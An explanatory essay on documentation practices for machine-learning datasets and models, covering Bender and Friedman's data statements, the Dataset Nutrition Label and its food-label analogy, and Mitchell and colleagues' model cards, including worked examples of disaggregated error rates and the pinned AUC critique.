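Bender and Friedman could show that it was possible to write data statements, but not that the statements would reduce bias, because that would depend on how people used them. They therefore used value scenarios, a technique from value sensitive design in which the designer imagines a technology in wide use over many years and the harms it might cause.

In Bender and Friedman's first scenario, an American university hospital builds a program that detects disease outbreaks from local tweets, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. The program performs badly there and leads doctors to order unnecessary tests. The cause is a third-party component that identifies each tweet's language. Its developers trained it only on edited American and British text, so it classifies many Nigerian tweets as "not English" and discards them. Bender and Friedman argue that the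 Abuja hospital's IT staff could have spotted the mismatch before using the program if every component had come with a data statement.

This failure is believable, and a line about the training data would contain the vital clue. But the scenario assumes that staff would read the statement for a minor component that neither hospital made, and realise that unfamiliar English might cause the component to discard tweets.

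In the second scenario, which concerns the whole field, data statements are routine by 2022. Funders compare them with surveys of the world's languages to find communities with no data, then pay for new datasets to fill the gaps. No single statement could reveal these gaps, and this use depends less on every developer reading carefully.

In the third scenario, meant as a warning, the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, proposes compulsory data statements in 2026, and a strict standard follows in 2028. Papers from under-represented regions then decline sharply because conferences reject them over missing or inadequate statements. Researchers also create fewer new datasets, since reusing an old one and copying its statement is easier. Bender and Friedman conclude that widespread use should come before any standard, with mentors to help newcomers, but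 they still want publishers to require the short form eventually.

The scenarios are useful for finding weak points in the proposal but are not evidence that it works. In 2024, McMillan-Major and colleagues still listed whether data statements reduce bias as an open research question.

### From nine headings to seventeen

The online workshop in May 2020 involved 38 practitioners from 16 countries and covered 29 datasets. Just over half the datasets were in varieties of English, and the other languages included Basque, Javanese and Yoruba. Participants drafted data statements by interviewing one another, using each heading as a question. The organisers found that an outsider's questions brought out the right amount of detail, and that participants found working this way more rewarding than writing alone.

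The drafts showed where the schema didn't fit. Many people filled the curation rationale with general background because it came first, so version 2 begins with a header and an executive summary. The summary has the same length and purpose as the old short form. People documenting translated texts had two languages to describe. Others used "recording quality" for scanning errors, unreliable access to online platforms and dead links, so the organisers broadened it and renamed it "capture quality".

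The hate-speech dataset could have used that broader heading. Waseem and Hovy released only the tweets' identification numbers and labels, so later users have to download the text from Twitter. Wiegand and colleagues list 16,165 tweets instead of 16,914, probably because some were no longer available.

Version 2, released in 2021, has 15 headings, including new ones for preprocessing, limitations, ethical review and a glossary. The organisers compared their draft with datasheets and expanded five descriptions as a result. They chose not to automate the writing, for much the same reason as Gebru and colleagues, but they encourage standard language tags so that software can tally which languages have data.

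Version 3, the 2024 guide by McMillan-Major and Bender, adds headings for distribution and maintenance, bringing the total to 17, and replaces "speaker" with "language user" to include people who sign. In a larger change, creators can also use it to plan a dataset, drafting the answers before they collect anything and revising them as they work. This version grew out of McMillan-Major's doctoral research on documentation with Deaf and Indigenous communities, and it gives a language community a say in many decisions. The community determines which demographic categories make sense locally and helps choose the licence. The creators publish the documentation in the community's language as well as in more widely spoken ones.

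This does more than warn later users, because a community that objects to commercial use can say so before recording begins. It also requires much more work from the creators. Bender and Friedman's estimate of two to three hours was for nine headings and did not include consultation. Almost all the workshop participants were dataset creators, so the workshop couldn't establish whether a hospital's IT staff or a member of the public would understand the resulting data statements.

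### Unknown writers and recognisable annotators

Data statements focus on people, so they are hard to write for web text, whose writers are often anonymous. McMillan-Major and Bender advise creators to state plainly what they don't know, and to estimate the writers' demographics from studies of a larger population, such as surveys of Wikipedia editors. They advise against using software to guess a person's gender from a name.

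Waseem and Hovy had tried to guess users' gender from names, pronouns and similar clues. They classified 50% as men and 2% as women, and could not classify the other 48%. The low figure for women may be due more to the method than to the users. But a survey of Twitter users would not have been much better, because the search terms had selected unusual tweets and a handful of people had written most of the hateful ones. For a dataset like this, "unknown" is probably the most useful answer, along with a count of tweets per account.

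Text written by a language model has no human author to describe, so the 2024 guide suggests describing the people in that model's training data, if those details are available. Dataset creators who used a commercial model will rarely have that information.

When a group is small, the demographic details that dataset creators collect can identify its members. Bender and Friedman recognise that publishing such details can compromise privacy, and suggest asking speakers and annotators for permission. The later guide recommends giving figures for the dataset as a whole and using ranges when there are few participants. But figures for a whole group can still identify people. The statement for the hate-speech tweets gives such figures for its experts, and lists one South Asian annotator and one native speaker of Swedish. Anyone who knew the group could probably name them, and people who label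 hate speech have good reason to fear being targeted with it.

Age can be reported as a range, but ethnicity and native language cannot. The creators could instead have merged the small categories and written that 12 of the 16 annotators had Danish as their only native language. Readers would have lost little, since one person is not enough to draw conclusions about South Asian annotators.

Merging doesn't help if the language itself identifies people. If a dialect has a dozen speakers left, naming it reveals who is in the dataset, and leaving it out defeats the purpose of the statement. Recordings of sign languages pose a similar problem, because blurring a signer's face can remove part of what they are saying. McMillan-Major and Bender suggest considering other protections in these cases, such as restricting who can see the videos.

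## The Dataset Nutrition Label

A Dataset Nutrition Label is a short summary of a dataset in standard blocks, meant to help a developer judge quickly whether the data suits a purpose. Datasheets and data statements consist of written answers, which their designers didn't want software to write. The first Dataset Nutrition Label combined written descriptions with statistics and charts that software generated from the data. Such software could have caught faults like the duplicate books in BookCorpus.

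Holland and colleagues wanted developers to see the label's results before training a model. Developers usually looked for bias only in a finished model, after they had spent the money to build it and when it might already have done harm.

### Food labels and privacy labels

The project began in 2018 in Assembly, a programme that the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center ran together. Berkman Klein Center's *The "Dataset Nutrition Label Project" Tackles Dataset Health and Standards* (2019) sums up its premise as "garbage in, garbage out". Kasia Chmielinski, who leads the project, recalls in Consumer Reports' *The Data Nutrition Project* that the team was eating leftover snacks and discussing how to judge data found on the internet when the conversation turned to food labels. Team members had noticed that they sometimes hesitated before eating something without a label, and they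 hoped developers would come to hesitate before using unlabelled data. They built a prototype in four months.

The US Congress passed the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act in 1990, requiring a standard "Nutrition Facts" panel on many foods. The panel compares the nutrients in a serving with a Daily Value, a reference amount for a whole day. Holland and colleagues borrowed its fixed format, the idea of a benchmark, and the black type on a white background. They cited surveys of self-reported behaviour in which more than 80% of consumers said they looked at the panel when choosing food, and about a third said they had stopped buying a product because of it. Consumers also said they found the Daily Value confusing.

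The second model was the Privacy Nutrition Label, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft designed to summarise how a company collects, uses and shares personal information. In user tests, people found information faster and more accurately with the label than with other formats. In a later book chapter, Holland and colleagues explain that they valued this example because no law required the label and its subject was less clear-cut than nutrients. The tests they cite measured whether people could find and understand the information, but not whether they then chose different companies.

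### The seven modules

The 2018 prototype has seven modules. Only the metadata module is required, and the label's author chooses among the others. Holland and colleagues assigned the ratings below.

| Module | Contents | Manual effort | Subjectivity | Exposure of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | File name, size, licence, dates, share of missing cells | High | Low | Low |
| Provenance | Source, contact details, version history | High | Low | Low |
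| Variables | A description of each column | High | Medium | Medium |
| Statistics | Simple statistics for every column | Low | Low | Medium |
| Pair plots | Charts comparing any two columns | Low | Low | High |
| Probabilistic model | Synthetic data from a statistical model of the dataset | Medium | High | High |
| Ground truth correlations | Comparisons with outside data, such as a census | Medium | Low | High |

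Software can produce the statistics and pair plots with almost no help. A person has to write most of the first three modules, although the program fills in what it can and marks the fields that remain. The last two modules require both a program and an author to choose the queries. In the probabilistic module, for example, the author might query how likely a certain drug is to appear in payments from each state.

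Charts can reveal the data behind them. If a dataset includes only one doctor from a small state, a chart of payments by state nearly reveals that doctor's income from drug companies. This is a problem for one of Holland and colleagues' more ambitious ideas, that a label might stand in for a dataset its owner won't release. Metadata and provenance are safe to publish, but the owner writes them and outsiders can't check them. The correlation module is the best suited to finding a racial pattern, but it is also one of the three with high exposure, so an owner who wanted to keep the data secret would have a legitimate reason to leave it out. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that the idea needs further investigation.

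### Payments to American doctors

Holland and colleagues built the prototype on Dollars for Docs, a database that the non-profit newsroom ProPublica compiled from US government records. It covers payments from makers of drugs and medical devices to doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015. The team chose it partly because ProPublica knew the data well and could answer questions about it. They limited the work to tables with fewer than 10,000 rows.

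In a subset of 500 rows, the statistics module immediately showed that the blood thinner Xarelto was the most frequent product and Aciphex the least. The pair plots linked California and New York with high spending. Holland and colleagues point out that a developer should then adjust for population, since large states would be expected to receive more. The probabilistic module suggested that New Jersey was likely to receive much more than most states for marketing Xarelto. The output did not include an explanation, and Holland and colleagues present such results only as prompts for further investigation.

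For its correlation module, "The Dataset Nutrition Label" matched postcodes in the payment data with the 2010 US census. Payments had a slight positive correlation with the share of white residents and a slight negative one with how rural a postcode was. A model trained to predict payments could pick up these patterns even without a column for race.

The prototype showed that one page could combine written descriptions, automatically generated statistics and comparisons with outside data. Holland and colleagues did not test whether developers who saw it chose better data or built better models.

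### How the choice of variable decides the warning

The correlation module uses the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. A value of +1 means that they rise together exactly, −1 that one falls exactly as the other rises, and 0 that they have no straight-line relationship. Suppose a dataset covers three postcodes:

| Postcode | Population | Group's share of population | Total payments | Payments per person |
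|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 60% | $6,000 | $6 |
| B | 5,000 | 30% | $20,000 | $4 |
| C | 10,000 | 10% | $30,000 | $3 |

The correlation between the group's share and total payments is −0.9998. A label with this figure would warn developers that places where the group's share is higher receive less money. But the correlation between the group's share and payments per person is +0.997, which would suggest the opposite.

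Both calculations are correct. Total payments are highest in postcode C because it has ten times as many people as postcode A, and the group happens to make up a larger share of the smaller postcodes. A developer whose model predicts totals needs to know about the negative correlation, since the model will tend to predict less for the group's neighbourhoods. A journalist who suspects that companies are targeting doctors in those neighbourhoods needs a rate instead, probably payments per doctor rather than per resident.

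Three postcodes are too few to establish anything about real payments, but the same reversal can occur with thousands. Holland and colleagues rated this module low for subjectivity, which is fair for the arithmetic but not for the choice of what to correlate. Their prototype let readers switch between total payments and spending per person, which helps, but only because someone had thought to calculate the second figure. Their account of ProPublica's data is inconsistent about whether this reversal occurred. They describe negative correlations between demographics and total payments and positive ones for spending per person, but they also report "similar overall trends" for the two measures.

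The module also depends on its reference data. The 2010 census was already a few years old when companies made these payments. Holland and colleagues warn that flawed reference data can make a comparison useless or even harmful, and suggest giving the reference datasets their own labels. A program that searches for postcodes may also miss them if the column is called "geographic area".

### Use cases and alerts

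After releasing the prototype, the team, now called the Data Nutrition Project, asked dataset owners, data scientists, analysts and product managers for their views. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) describes three main complaints. One fixed label couldn't be relevant to everyone, because people use the same data for so many purposes. Many data scientists wanted to deal with problems in their data but lacked the time, expertise or tools to find the relevant information. And people choosing a dataset usually had a use in mind, so they wanted to know about problems with that use rather than general facts.

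The second generation, which the team previewed in 2020, is therefore designed around the reader's purpose. It is a web page with three panes. The first is an overview with nine badges for matters such as the licence, the funding source, how often the data changes and whether anyone has reviewed its quality or ethics. In the second pane, the reader selects a use and then what the model should predict, such as the diagnosis in a photograph of a skin lesion. The page then displays alerts about known problems with that use. The third pane has longer written answers to questions, many of them borrowed from datasheets.

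This design could handle the three postcodes better than a chart can. For anyone comparing drug marketing between areas, the label's author could add an alert that totals rise with population and explain how to calculate a rate. Chmielinski gives a real example in the label for a New York City housing dataset. For one suggested use, predicting the number of rent-stabilised homes, the label includes an alert that some of the existing counts are estimates, with instructions for identifying and removing them.

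The alerts also have a colour scale. Red means that there is no known remedy, yellow that there is one, and green that the note is only for information. Readers could easily misunderstand the scale, because it shows how fixable a problem is, not how serious. A few missing values in an unimportant column could be red, while a licence that forbids the reader's whole project could be yellow. The project's guide to the label gives missing data as its example of a red alert and usage restrictions as its example of a yellow one. But statisticians often estimate missing values, and Holland and colleagues had presented coping with missing data as an advantage of their probabilistic module.

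A reader whose purpose isn't on the list gets no alerts specific to it, and might take their absence as a good sign. Chmielinski and colleagues recognise that a label can miss harms from uses nobody anticipated. They also dropped the quantitative modules, although they planned to restore some later. Without charts, which can reveal problems that everybody has missed, a label depends on what the dataset's owner or another expert already knows.

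The team worked on second-generation labels for the New York housing data, state-level Covid-19 figures and two collections of skin-cancer images. The Covid data kept changing, so the team dated the label and concentrated on information that would stay true unless the dataset's columns or uses changed.

### The third generation

The Data Nutrition Project dates the third generation of the label to 2022. Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project* describes a page with four areas: information about the label, metadata, a matrix of uses, and "inference risks". The matrix separates intended uses from high-risk ones, so readers see the warnings without first selecting a purpose. The label also covers how the creators cleaned the data, which groups of people the data includes, and any ethical or technical reviews.

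Label Maker, an online tool that the team planned to release in early 2023, lets dataset creators make their own labels. According to *Assessing Datasets with Data Nutrition Labels*, a Data x Direction newsletter article, the tool has 51 questions and depends heavily on the judgement of whoever answers them. The article also considers labels best suited to structured data and less suited to text, images or sensor readings. The form is about as long as a datasheet, but readers still get a one-page summary.

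The project is now a non-profit organisation that also sells consulting, training and a "Label-as-a-Service" for companies with private data. It studied data quality with the United Nations' Humanitarian Data Exchange in 2023 and has worked with a dermatologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center on a framework for auditing medical AI. Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Data Nutrition Project* (2022), a directory entry last updated in April 2025, lists it as active.

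The project offers to work with companies on a "certified" label, but in 2024 it was still refining how it validated labels. Its labels don't give a pass or fail mark, because the project holds that no dataset is perfect. Without a defined standard to meet, it isn't clear what a certified label would establish beyond the project's involvement. The company would presumably be paying for the work.

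### How well the food comparison holds

Nutrition labels depend on some agreement about what to measure. Food scientists can measure the grams of salt or sugar in a product, but they still argue about how those amounts affect health. *What is the Likely Impact of the Proposed Food and Drug Administration Front-of-Package Criteria on the Labeling of Foods?* (2026) argues that judging foods only by added sugar, saturated fat and sodium is crude, because limits on these nutrients apply to a whole diet. In *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods*, Mayne (2026), a former US Food and Drug Administration official, describes a similar dispute about a draft American definition that would count some yogurts and wholegrain breads as ultra-processed.

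There is much less agreement about datasets, even about what to measure. Skin tone matters a great deal in a collection of skin-cancer photographs but has no obvious counterpart in a table of rent-stabilised flats. The 2018 label left most modules up to the author, and later versions also left the alerts and uses. This flexibility is sensible, but it means that two honest people could produce quite different labels for the same dataset.

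Reference values are even harder to transfer from food to datasets. The Daily Value for sodium, which is the recommended limit, is 2,300 milligrams. A label that the FDA proposed in January 2025 would rate a serving as "high" in sodium if it contained at least 20% of that amount, or 460 milligrams. The same threshold can apply to soup and cereal because both count toward the same person's daily intake. Datasets have no equivalent of a daily diet. Comparing a dataset with a census can show that a group is under-represented, but not how many examples of that group a particular model needs.

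The Dataset Nutrition Label is voluntary, unlike the Nutrition Facts panel, which American food companies must print by law. US regulators have, however, borrowed the "nutrition label" idea for some health software. Experience with voluntary food labels has not been encouraging. Australia and New Zealand introduced the voluntary Health Star Rating, which scores packaged foods from half a star to five stars, in 2014. Food & Drink Business' *Ministers move to mandate Health Star Ratings* reports that by late 2025 it was on 39% of intended products in Australia and 36% in New Zealand, against a target of 70%. Ministers voted in February 2026 to begin making it compulsory.

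*Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices* (Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan, 2023), a review of 39 studies, found that food manufacturers tended to put voluntary labels on their healthier products. Careful dataset creators may likewise be the most willing to fill in 51 questions, which would leave the worst data unlabelled.

This selective labelling also makes comparison difficult, just as a shopper can compare two cereals by their labels only if both have one. Even if every dataset had a label, a developer who needs New York eviction records may find only one suitable dataset, and a similar one from Chicago is no substitute. Chmielinski and colleagues planned a tool for comparing datasets for a given use, which is probably the right basis. Holland and colleagues had also imagined a central archive of labels that developers could search.

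### What food labels change

Even where these conditions hold, food labels have modest effects on shoppers. Cochrane's *Can calorie (energy) labelling change people's selection and consumption of food or alcohol?* (2025) combined 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants. Calorie labels led people to select food with 1.8% less energy, or 11 kilocalories less in a 600-kilocalorie meal. The reviewers were confident in this result. The estimated reduction in what people ate was larger, at 35 kilocalories, but the evidence for it was weak.

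The design of a label seems to matter more than the amount of information on it. In *Nutrition Info and Other Front-of-Package Labels and Simulated Food and Beverage Purchases*, Grummon, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 5,636 American adults to shop in a simulated online supermarket with one of six labelling systems. The comparison group saw only labels identifying healthier foods, and its purchases scored 58.5 out of 100 for healthfulness. A version of the FDA's proposed label, which rates three nutrients as low, medium or high, made essentially no difference to the score. An overall rating from "poor" to "best" raised it by 2.4 points. The trial had no group without labels, so it can't show how any of the systems compares with having no labels.

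Labels may do more by changing what companies sell. In studies of Chile's compulsory warning labels, Ganderats-Fuentes and Morgan found that sugar in sweetened drinks fell by more than 30% on average. Labels that gave numbers without guidance had no effect on recipes, though only two studies had examined them. Chilean manufacturers mostly reformulated products already close to the limit, and changed them just enough to avoid a warning.

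These results support the project's move from statistics to alerts, since people seem to respond better when a label interprets the facts for them. They give less support to its refusal to rate datasets. But an overall rating would have the same weakness as the general scores in DataRubrics, since a dataset's quality depends on its purpose. A rating for each use would avoid this, and the third generation's division into intended and high-risk uses comes close to that. Developers may also respond differently from shoppers, because they may spend hours choosing a single dataset, and a problem that ruins their project is a stronger reason to read a label than 11 kilocalories is for a shopper.

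Chmielinski has compared the redesigned label to warnings about gluten and allergens, which seems a better analogy than the nutrition panel. Peanuts are harmless to most people and dangerous to a few, so a peanut warning can work without a Daily Value or an overall score, as long as readers know their own allergies. Datasets are harder to label because the label's author has to guess what someone may later build with the data, whereas food companies know which allergens to look for.

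## Model cards

A model card is a document of one or two pages that accompanies a trained model and describes what its creator built it for and how well it works. Its main feature is disaggregated evaluation, in which the creator reports performance separately for each group of people or set of conditions. Datasheets, data statements and Dataset Nutrition Labels describe data, but a developer choosing between two trained models also needs to know how often each one makes mistakes and for which groups.

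Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed model cards so that people could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. They pointed to other fields where testers had overlooked differences between groups. Crash tests used no dummies with typically female characteristics until researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Some drugs tested only on men led to overdoses in women.

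### The nine sections

| Section | Question it answers | Readers who most need it |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model, when, and which version is this? | Everyone, including readers looking for conflicts of interest |
| Intended use | What is it for, who is it for, and what should nobody use it for? | Organisations deciding whether to adopt it |
| Factors | Which groups, equipment and surroundings might change its performance, and which did the creator test? | Policymakers and people the model affects |
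| Metrics | Which kinds of error did the creator measure, and why those? | Software developers who build on its outputs |
| Evaluation data | What did the creator test it on? | Specialists who want to repeat the test |
| Training data | What did the creator train it on? | Developers who plan to adapt it |
| Quantitative analyses | How well does it work for each group and combination of groups? | Organisations comparing models, policymakers, people the model affects |
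| Ethical considerations | Which harms did the creator consider, and what did they do about them? | Policymakers and people the model affects |
| Caveats and recommendations | What remains untested? | Anyone about to use it |

Mitchell and colleagues name particular readers for only a few entries, so the right-hand column is partly inferred from their list of the people a card should serve. In the paper's October 2018 draft, that list began with "general users" and included consumers. The final list begins with AI practitioners and leaves out consumers, which seems realistic for a document with many error rates and confidence intervals. It still includes people the model affects, who might use a card to seek a remedy.

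The intended-use section determines much of what follows it. A model for recognising plants in the Pacific Northwest needs different test photographs from one for plants worldwide, and a creator can't decide which groups of people to test without knowing where the model will be used and on whom. Creators should also list out-of-scope uses, especially those a reader could easily mistake for intended ones. The paper gives the example of a warning not to use a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).

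Creators list under "factors" everything they expect to affect performance, including equipment such as cameras and surroundings such as dim light. They then list the factors they actually tested and explain any difference. For example, a face-analysis company that listed skin type as relevant but had no results by skin type would have to explain why.

The requirements are stricter for evaluation data than for training data. The evaluation data should include datasets that outsiders can obtain, and it should cover difficult cases as well as typical ones. For a model meant for a workplace where everyone is similar, the paper suggests a second test set with children, elderly people and others from outside that workplace. If the training data is proprietary, the creator may keep it secret but should at least describe how it is distributed across groups.

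### Unitary and intersectional results

Unitary results cover one characteristic at a time, such as the error rate for women or for people over 60, while intersectional results cover combinations, such as the error rate for women over 60. The idea of intersectionality comes from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate it with one of the lawsuits she discussed, in which five Black women sued General Motors.

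The women had lost their jobs at the company's St. Louis plant, which laid off its most recently hired workers first. According to the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant had employed only one Black woman before 1970, as a janitor, although it had employed other women to make seats and upholstery. Most of the Black women at the plant had started in 1973, so they had very little seniority when a recession came. In January 1974 the company cut the workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378, and every Black woman except the janitor lost her job.

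The district court was willing to consider race or sex separately, "but not a combination of both". It held that the seniority system could not be perpetuating past sex discrimination because the company had hired women for years. Crenshaw (1989) pointed out in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* that those women were white. The court also dismissed the race claim and recommended joining it to another case against the same employer, but the plaintiffs objected that their claim was not purely about race. Crenshaw compared their position to an accident at a crossroads, where the cars may have come from any one direction or from several at once.

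The appeal judges did not fully accept the district court's reasoning, but they upheld part of its decision on other grounds.

General Motors hired Emma DeGraffenreid in June 1973 and laid her off seven months later. Mitchell and colleagues simplify her case, writing that she had no chance of a job there because the company hired white women as secretaries and Black men for the factory. They are still right that error rates calculated for one attribute at a time, called unitary error rates, can hide differences between intersectional groups. Suppose a model is tested on equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. It makes errors on 20% of the Black women and 20% of the white men, and none on anyone else. The unitary error rate is then 10% for women, for men, for Black people and for white people, and a card with only those four figures would suggest that the model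 treats everyone alike.

Differences in error rates between groups rarely cancel out exactly, but they can still be hard to see. In the *Gender Shades* test, Face++ did almost equally well on darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men, but its error rate was nearly six times as high for darker-skinned women as for lighter-skinned women. Anyone who tested it only on men would have concluded that skin type didn't affect its accuracy.

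Intersectional results are less certain because each added attribute makes the groups smaller. If a tester divided the 1,270 portraits from *Gender Shades* evenly by two sexes, six skin types and four age bands, each of the 48 groups would have about 26 portraits. A model that got three of the 26 wrong could plausibly have a true error rate from 4% to 29%. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask creators to provide confidence intervals, which show this uncertainty, wherever they can.

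The tester also has to know who belongs to which group. The paper recommends using the labels people choose for themselves, or stating clearly that the labels record how someone else perceived them.

### Four ways of counting errors

A single error rate is not enough for a model with yes-or-no outputs, because its two kinds of mistake can have very different consequences. In a model that classifies whether the person in a photograph is smiling, a true positive is a smiling face labeled as smiling, and a true negative is an unsmiling face labeled as not smiling. A false positive is an unsmiling face labeled as smiling, and a false negative is a smiling face labeled as not smiling.

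These four counts give four error rates, each with a different denominator. The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model marks as smiling, and the false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it marks as not smiling. The false discovery rate is the share of the model's "smiling" answers that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of its "not smiling" answers that are wrong.

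Here is an invented test on two groups, with 1,000 photographs of each. TP, FN, FP and TN stand for the four counts.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | | 450 | 90 |
| False negatives (FN) | | 50 | 10 |
| False positives (FP) | | 50 | 90 |
| True negatives (TN) | | 450 | 810 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
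| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | 10% | 50% |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | 10% | 1.2% |

The first three rates are the same for both groups. But when the model marks somebody in group B as smiling, it is wrong half the time, compared with one time in ten for group A. This is because 500 people in group A are smiling and only 100 in group B. The model wrongly marks the same proportion of unsmiling faces as smiling in both groups, but group B has many more unsmiling faces and far fewer smiling ones, so mistakes make up a larger share of the faces marked as smiling.

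If *p* is the share of people in a group who are smiling, the relationship is:

False discovery rate = FPR × (1 − *p*) / [FPR × (1 − *p*) + (1 − FNR) × *p*]

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. For group B this is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%.

A creator can't correct the difference without making the groups unequal by another measure. To bring group B's false discovery rate down to 10% while still finding 90 of its 100 smiles, the model could make only 10 false positives. Its false positive rate for group B would then be 1.1%, against 10% for group A. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier proofs that several such fairness measures cannot all be equal across groups in real conditions, even approximately.

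Somebody therefore has to decide which error matters most, and the people affected may disagree. In surveillance, for example, the operators may care most about false negatives because they don't want to miss anyone, while the people under surveillance may care most about false positives. Mitchell and colleagues, who give this example, advise creators to publish all four rates and explain which ones they prioritized and why.

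Its definitions of the last two rates are unreliable, though. The final version literally describes negative predictions that are "incorrectly predicted to be positive", which is impossible because a prediction can't be both negative and positive. The earlier draft defines both rates as the share of all predictions that are wrong. That is the ordinary error rate, which is 10% for both groups in the table, so a creator who followed the draft would miss the difference between them.

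### The smile detector

The first of the paper's two example cards is for a smile detector that researchers at Google and the University of Toronto trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Its intended uses are adding cartoon smiles to pictures, finding photographs of people smiling, and describing images to blind people. The card warns against using it to detect emotions, because the annotators judged only whether a face appeared to be smiling.

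Mitchell and colleagues tested the smile detector by age and sex. They found a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, so many of the older men it marked as smiling were not. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the detector missed more of their smiles. They conclude that the detector may not suit a diverse range of people and is probably most useful for tasks like picking out "fun moments" from an album.

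That is reasonable for an album, where a few photos of unsmiling older men do no harm. It is less reassuring for blind users, who can't check whether the man in the picture is really smiling. The card lists the two uses side by side, although the same error matters much more for blind users. The paper explains the problem with older men in its body text but not on the card, so someone who has only the card would have to find it in the charts.

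The worked example suggests another possible explanation for the result, which is that older men in CelebA smile less often than other people in the dataset. The detector could then have a high false discovery rate for them even if it is no worse at classifying their faces. The paper suggests further training on pictures of older men, but this would help less if that explanation is right. Readers could calculate the share of smiling faces in each group from the four rates by rearranging the formula above, but few would. It would be simpler for the card to list the number of smiling and unsmiling faces in each group.

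The smile detector's card clearly discloses what the researchers did not test. It lists race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as relevant factors, explains that no public dataset of smiles had labels for them, and repeats under caveats that there are no results for race and skin type. The ethical considerations entry is much less detailed. The template has prompts about possible harms, who might suffer them, and what the creator did to reduce them, but the entry states only that the pictures show public figures and that the researchers inferred no new information about them.

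### Two versions of a toxicity classifier

The second card covers a commercial product, Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. The API scores how likely people are to find an online comment "toxic", meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Jigsaw intended the scores to help human moderators and to give feedback to people writing comments. The card advises against fully automated moderation and against using the scores to judge individuals. The October 2018 draft also listed a third intended use, letting readers filter the comments they see, but the final card does not.

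The card compares version 1 of the classifier with version 5. Version 1 did badly on comments containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", which matched complaints from some users. By version 5 Jigsaw had changed the training to reduce this problem, and the scores were much more even. Mitchell and colleagues use the comparison to argue that every release needs a new card. They also suggest that Jigsaw might have found the fault earlier if it had written cards from the start. This is plausible, since a tester who had to fill in a row for "gay" would have seen the low score, but the tester would first have had to think of including it.

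Jigsaw kept the training data private. The card describes it as comments from forums such as Wikipedia and *The New York Times*, labeled by crowdworkers, but omits how many comments mention each group and how many of those are toxic. Under the template, a card should include this breakdown even when the data is proprietary, so this one doesn't meet the paper's own minimum. The breakdown would have been useful because a classifier can easily learn to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity if most of the training comments containing the word are abusive.

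The test sentences were artificial, made by inserting different identity terms into the same templates. This allowed a fair comparison of the terms, but the card lists as a limitation that such sentences cover only a small range of what people actually write.

### The trouble with pinned AUC

The toxicity card reports a single measure, pinned AUC. Ordinary AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. To calculate the pinned version for the word "gay", a tester mixes comments containing the word with an equal number drawn from the whole test set. If the classifier gives high scores to harmless comments about gay people, many of them will outrank toxic comments about other things, and the pinned AUC will fall.

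In March 2019, two months after the model cards paper appeared at a conference, a team at Jigsaw criticized this measure in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). They showed that the result depends on how many of a group's comments are toxic, as well as on how the classifier treats them. One member of the team, Lucy Vasserman, had also co-written the model cards paper.

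Version 1 of the classifier had a pinned AUC of 0.87 for "gay" on a test set in which half the comments for each term were toxic. Researchers then deleted half of the harmless comments containing the word, so that about two-thirds of the remaining comments with it were toxic. The average score over 100 random deletions was 0.91, which made the classifier look less biased although it had not changed.

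Pinned AUC is a weighted average of four comparisons between toxic and harmless comments. The fault shows up in the comparison between harmless comments containing "gay" and toxic comments from the general sample. By Borkan and colleagues' formula, the deletions reduce the weight of this comparison from 25% in the balanced test set to about 17%. They raise the weight of the opposite comparison, between toxic comments containing "gay" and harmless ones from the general sample, from 25% to about 34%. A classifier that overreacts to the word will do very well on that opposite comparison, which raises the average.

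The figures on the original card are probably sound, because its artificial test set was balanced. But Mitchell and colleagues also suggest pinned AUC to other creators, and real comments are seldom balanced. Harmless comments are often a small share of the real comments containing "gay", so pinned AUC would tend to hide the kind of bias that Jigsaw had found. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), by most of the same researchers, presents a better option. A tester calculates three separate AUCs, one for comments within the group, one for the group's harmless comments against toxic ones from elsewhere, and one for the group's toxic comments against harmless ones from elsewhere. The proportions in the test set then don't hide the bias, and a reader can see which kind of mistake the classifier is making.

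### Relying on the writer

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy and usefulness depend on "the integrity of the creator(s)". They thought cards were unlikely, at least in the near term, to become standardised enough to prevent misleading results, whether deliberate or accidental.

A model card can mislead readers even when all its figures are correct. The creator of the model in the table above, for example, could publish its accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate for both groups but leave out the false discovery rate. Honest creators can also mislead people, such as by using pinned AUC on real comments.

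CelebA and the artificial test sentences are public, so anyone with access to the two models could repeat the tests, but nobody outside Jigsaw could check the description of its training comments. For claims that outsiders can't check, the paper recommends using other methods alongside cards, such as third-party audits, deliberate attempts to make a model fail, and better ways for users to report problems.

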